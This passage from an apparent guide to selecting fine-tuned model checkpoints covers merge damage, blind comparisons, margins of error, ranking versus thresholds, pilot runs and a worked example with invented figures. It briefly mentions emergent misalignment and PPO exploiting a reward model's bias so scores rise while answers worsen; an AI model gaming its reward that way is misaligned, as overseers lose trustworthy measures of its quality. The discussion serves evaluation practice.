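Developers can damage a good checkpoint after SFT. In *Playpen* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to play dialogue games by training a small set of added weights, then merged those weights into the base model before DPO. The model scored 46.8 before merging and 47.8 after a merge at full precision. Merging into a copy of the base model compressed to 4 bits lowered the score to 33.5 or 30.1, depending on the precision of the merge.

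The score multiplies the share of games the model completed by the quality of its play. In the better of the two compressed merges, completion fell only from 75% to 70%, but quality fell from 62 to 48. A format check would have missed most of this damage, which was found by repeating one benchmark on the merged weights.

When a score suddenly collapses, the cause is more likely to be a fault than lost ability. When Ettinger and colleagues added conversations with special chat markers to the base model's training data, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49% to 0%. The model had begun writing the markers in its answers, so more mathematics data would have been the wrong remedy.

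Other faults leave the scores unchanged. After Hugging Face fixed the bug that had deleted SmolLM3's system messages, the model's benchmark scores did not change. A dataset for an earlier model in the family looked excellent on paper, but the model trained on it answered "How are you?" with equations. A developer can find both problems by chatting with the model for a few minutes.

For format, 300 clean samples put the failure rate for that kind of prompt below about 1%.

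#### Quality, facts and abilities

People, or a model that played no part in producing the demonstrations, should compare responses without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. The order of the two responses should vary, because judges can favour one position. The prompts should come from the intended users and be absent from the SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues searched their training data for eight-token sequences from the test questions and removed examples that matched at least half of a question's sequences.

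The comparison with the base model is fairer if the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples, since without them it may not answer at all. If the team has sorted the questions by whether the base model knew the answers, it can separate knowledge that SFT damaged from knowledge the model never had.

Both models should answer the same questions, because this reduces the noise. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the checkpoint gets 50 wrong that the base model got right, and 30 right that the base model got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 2 points, and the 95% margin of error is

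$$\pm\,1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{50+30-(50-30)^2/1000}}{1000}\approx\pm1.7\text{ points}$$

With separate sets of 1,000 questions and accuracies near 70%, the margin would be about 4 points, and the team could not tell whether anything had changed.

#### Unrelated prompts

The test for a model fine-tuned on code should include questions about money, health and politics, and the test for a medical model should include some about code. Because emergent misalignment varies between questions, 300 different prompts are more useful than ten responses to each of 30. If a fault appears, the team should train small models on each data source separately to find where it came from. Deleting the examples that visibly show the fault may do little to fix it, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini's confusion about dates.

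#### Spread and coverage

With verifiable rewards, pass@k is the natural test of coverage. If the rewards come from a learned reward model, people can compare the response it scores highest out of 16 with a random one.

Spread should not be the only criterion. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) uses both spread and mean reward to choose a checkpoint from a PPO run, taking one with a high mean from before the standard deviation dropped sharply. The same rule could apply to supervised checkpoints, although the paper did not use it on them.

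Low entropy alone is a weak reason to reject a candidate checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues' DPO checkpoint had lower entropy than their SFT checkpoint but a higher pass@k on competition mathematics, and it was the better starting point for RLVR.

### When to set a limit and when to rank

An absolute limit makes sense when a team can describe the consequences of a failure. For example, a checkpoint whose saved weights differ from the trained ones should fail, however many good answers it gives. A team can also base a limit on malformed responses on how many the next stage can handle.

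For release, Stoianov and colleagues required that professional assessors find critical errors in fewer than 5% of the conversation segments they reviewed. In the main trial, the assessors found such errors in 0.7% of 722 segments, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 1.6%. The upper end of the interval should be below the limit, since a low rate in a small sample can be luck. If the limit is 5%, a team needs at least 59 reviewed answers, with no critical errors, to meet this standard.

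The values of loss, entropy, win rate and reward depend on the data or the judge, so ranking checkpoints on them is safer than applying a fixed threshold. Stoianov and colleagues had four language models judge hallucinations. All four ranked the GRPO agent above the SFT agent, but the hallucination rate varied with the judge and its instructions. A rule such as "under 10% hallucinations" could therefore pass or fail the same checkpoint depending on the judge.

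Ranking checkpoints puts the best one first even if all of them are bad. Including the base model and the last accepted checkpoint in the ranking helps keep a bad checkpoint from coming first.

### Sampling error in comparisons

If judges prefer one checkpoint in a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 500 comparisons near an even split, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is ±4.4 percentage points, so a win rate of 53% is compatible with either checkpoint being better. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. Five judges on each of 100 prompts also make 500 judgements, but if the judges nearly always agree, the margin is close to the ±9.8 points for 100 comparisons.

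Comparing two candidates directly is more efficient than comparing each with a third model. If each candidate has a separate set of 500 comparisons with the third model, the margin of error on the difference between their win rates is about 6.2 points.

Benchmark scores also vary between runs, because models usually sample their answers. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations. The last column below shows the corresponding 95% margin on the difference between two single runs.

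| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs | Margin on a difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.48 | ±4.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 1.24 | ±3.4 |
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 0.88 | ±2.4 |
| MATH | 0.25 | ±0.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.22 | ±0.6 |

A two-point lead would be convincing on MATH but meaningless on GPQA. The margins cover only the variation from repeated sampling on the same questions. Using a different set of questions or a different training run would add more uncertainty. Repeated evaluation also takes a lot of compute. During development of the 7-billion-parameter model, evaluation used 10% to 20% of the compute budget.

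### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

The more candidates a team compares on one set of prompts, the more likely the winner was lucky. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50% against the same baseline. With 500 comparisons each, the standard error is 2.24 percentage points. The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the winner would appear to win about 53.4% of comparisons. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate is often smaller.

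A log of design decisions in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) shows how hard it is to rank models with a small validation set. The log reports scores for merged models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Averaging two models with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 solved 12 tasks, averaging the same two with weights of 0.30 and 0.70 solved only 5, and an equal average of three checkpoints solved 10. If all three merged models had a true success rate of 18%, their scores would vary at least this much about one time in six. Choosing the model that solved 12 tasks was reasonable, but it may not be better than the others.

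To avoid inflated scores, a team can select a checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure it on another. In Chang and colleagues' mathematics runs, the selected checkpoint's advantage almost disappeared on new problems. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use of their 500 conversations may have inflated the reported scores, though their live trial provided an independent check. If the difference between two candidates is within the margin of error, a team can treat them as tied and use another test to decide.

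#### Why the reward model should not be the only judge

Testing checkpoints on fresh prompts does not correct a reward model's bias. Each checkpoint's score combines the real quality of its responses with the reward model's error, such as scoring long answers too highly. If quality and error are unrelated and vary equally between candidates, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. With more prompts, a team would only measure the same bias more precisely. PPO against the same reward model would then increase the error further, so a team that also used that model to judge the final policy could see scores rise steadily while the responses got worse.

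People or a separately trained model should therefore make at least one of the comparisons. Even then, the judge may measure the wrong thing. Stoianov and colleagues rewarded one of their two GRPO agents for matching the templates that human operators used. A judge of template-guided answers, which the team had calibrated against human annotations, preferred this agent to the other in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. In the live trial, the preferred agent closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, and the other closed 84.4%. Each agent had about 3,800 customers, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge had measured much the same quality that training had optimised, and that quality did not make the agent more useful.

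### Pilot runs

A pilot runs the next training stage on a candidate checkpoint for a small fraction of its planned length. It can reveal faults that quicker tests missed, such as a policy whose answers keep getting longer. Developers should use the real reward and prompts, and have an independent judge compare responses from before and after the pilot. If none of the candidates improves, the cause is more likely to be the reward or the training settings than the checkpoints.

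Pilot runs poorly predict which candidate will finish best. The early steps mostly make common good responses more common, so a narrow checkpoint can improve quickly and then stop improving. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not reach the highest final score.

Scores can change a lot late in training. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 34.4 before reinforcement learning, 47.6 after 750 steps and 68.1 after 2,300. Stopping at 750 steps would have shown only about two-fifths of the eventual gain. At the same three points, its AlpacaEval score fell from 78.6 to 74.2 to 69.1. The rewards in this run came mainly from checking answers, with a language model judging the chat responses.

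Training reward can also be misleading. Ettinger and colleagues chose their reinforcement learning data using runs of 500 to 1,000 steps from an intermediate SFT checkpoint. Training on a single domain produced higher rewards in that domain than training on the full mixture, but no better benchmark results. Rombach and colleagues' process diagrams showed that two pilot runs with the same settings can also differ widely.

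Kang and colleagues suggest an alternative for teams with many candidates, though it takes more compute. The team completes reinforcement learning for a few candidates, fits a line relating an earlier measurement, such as pass@64, to their final scores, and uses it to predict the final scores of the rest. A line fitted to only a few runs could be far off, and a method used in mathematics may not work with a learned reward model, so it needs testing there first.

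### A choice between two checkpoints

Suppose a team has two checkpoints that both pass the tests of pipeline, format and unrelated behaviour. It trained checkpoint A on all the demonstrations. It trained checkpoint B for fewer epochs, after removing claims from the demonstrations that the base model had not already learned. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
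| Validation loss on the same held-out demonstrations | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Wins in 500 blind comparisons of single responses | 280 (56%) | 220 (44%) |
| Errors on 1,000 questions that the base model answered correctly | 60 | 25 |
| Mean reward | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average standard deviation of reward within a prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average reward of the best response in 16 | 0.93 | 1.44 |
| Wins in 500 blind comparisons of the best response in 16 | 215 (43%) | 285 (57%) |

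The difference in validation loss is weak evidence for A. The held-out demonstrations contain the same kind of unknown claims that the team removed from B's training data, so B is penalized for not having learned to produce them. A's win rate is better evidence, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 60%. The difference in factual errors is also real. If A alone makes 50 of the errors, B alone makes 15 and both make 10, A's error rate is 3.5 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

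If the team releases the model as it is, users will receive single responses, so the comparison of single responses matters most. B's wider spread then doesn't help, because it also gives some users worse answers. For a tool that drafts letters, A is the better choice. For one that answers questions of fact, the team might allow new errors on at most 4% of them. A exceeds that limit and B stays within it, whatever the raters preferred. The team should also ask raters to check facts, because A may have won some comparisons with confident but false details.

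If PPO with a learned reward model comes next, B is the better starting point. Both the reward model and people score B's best responses higher than A's, and PPO can make such responses more common. PPO can probably also make up A's lead in single responses. A's new factual errors are harder to repair, since labellers may not notice them and the reward model may not penalise them.

A short pilot could still point to A. Suppose the mean rewards after $x$ steps of PPO are

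$$R_A(x)=0.4+0.6\,\frac{x}{x+50},\qquad R_B(x)=0.2+1.4\,\frac{x}{x+300}$$

After 200 steps, A has a reward of 0.88 and B 0.76. B overtakes A after about 320 steps, and by 1,000 steps A has 0.97 and B 1.28. If the team can run only 200 steps in total, A is the better start by this measure. For a run of 1,000 steps, choosing by the pilot would be a mistake, because B ends with the higher reward.

The answer could change again if the next stage were different. For RLVR, the team should replace the reward figures with pass@k on the training problems. For DPO on existing pairs, the spread of the checkpoint's own samples matters less. The team should check which checkpoint better separates preferred from rejected responses, as Li and colleagues do with RewardRank.
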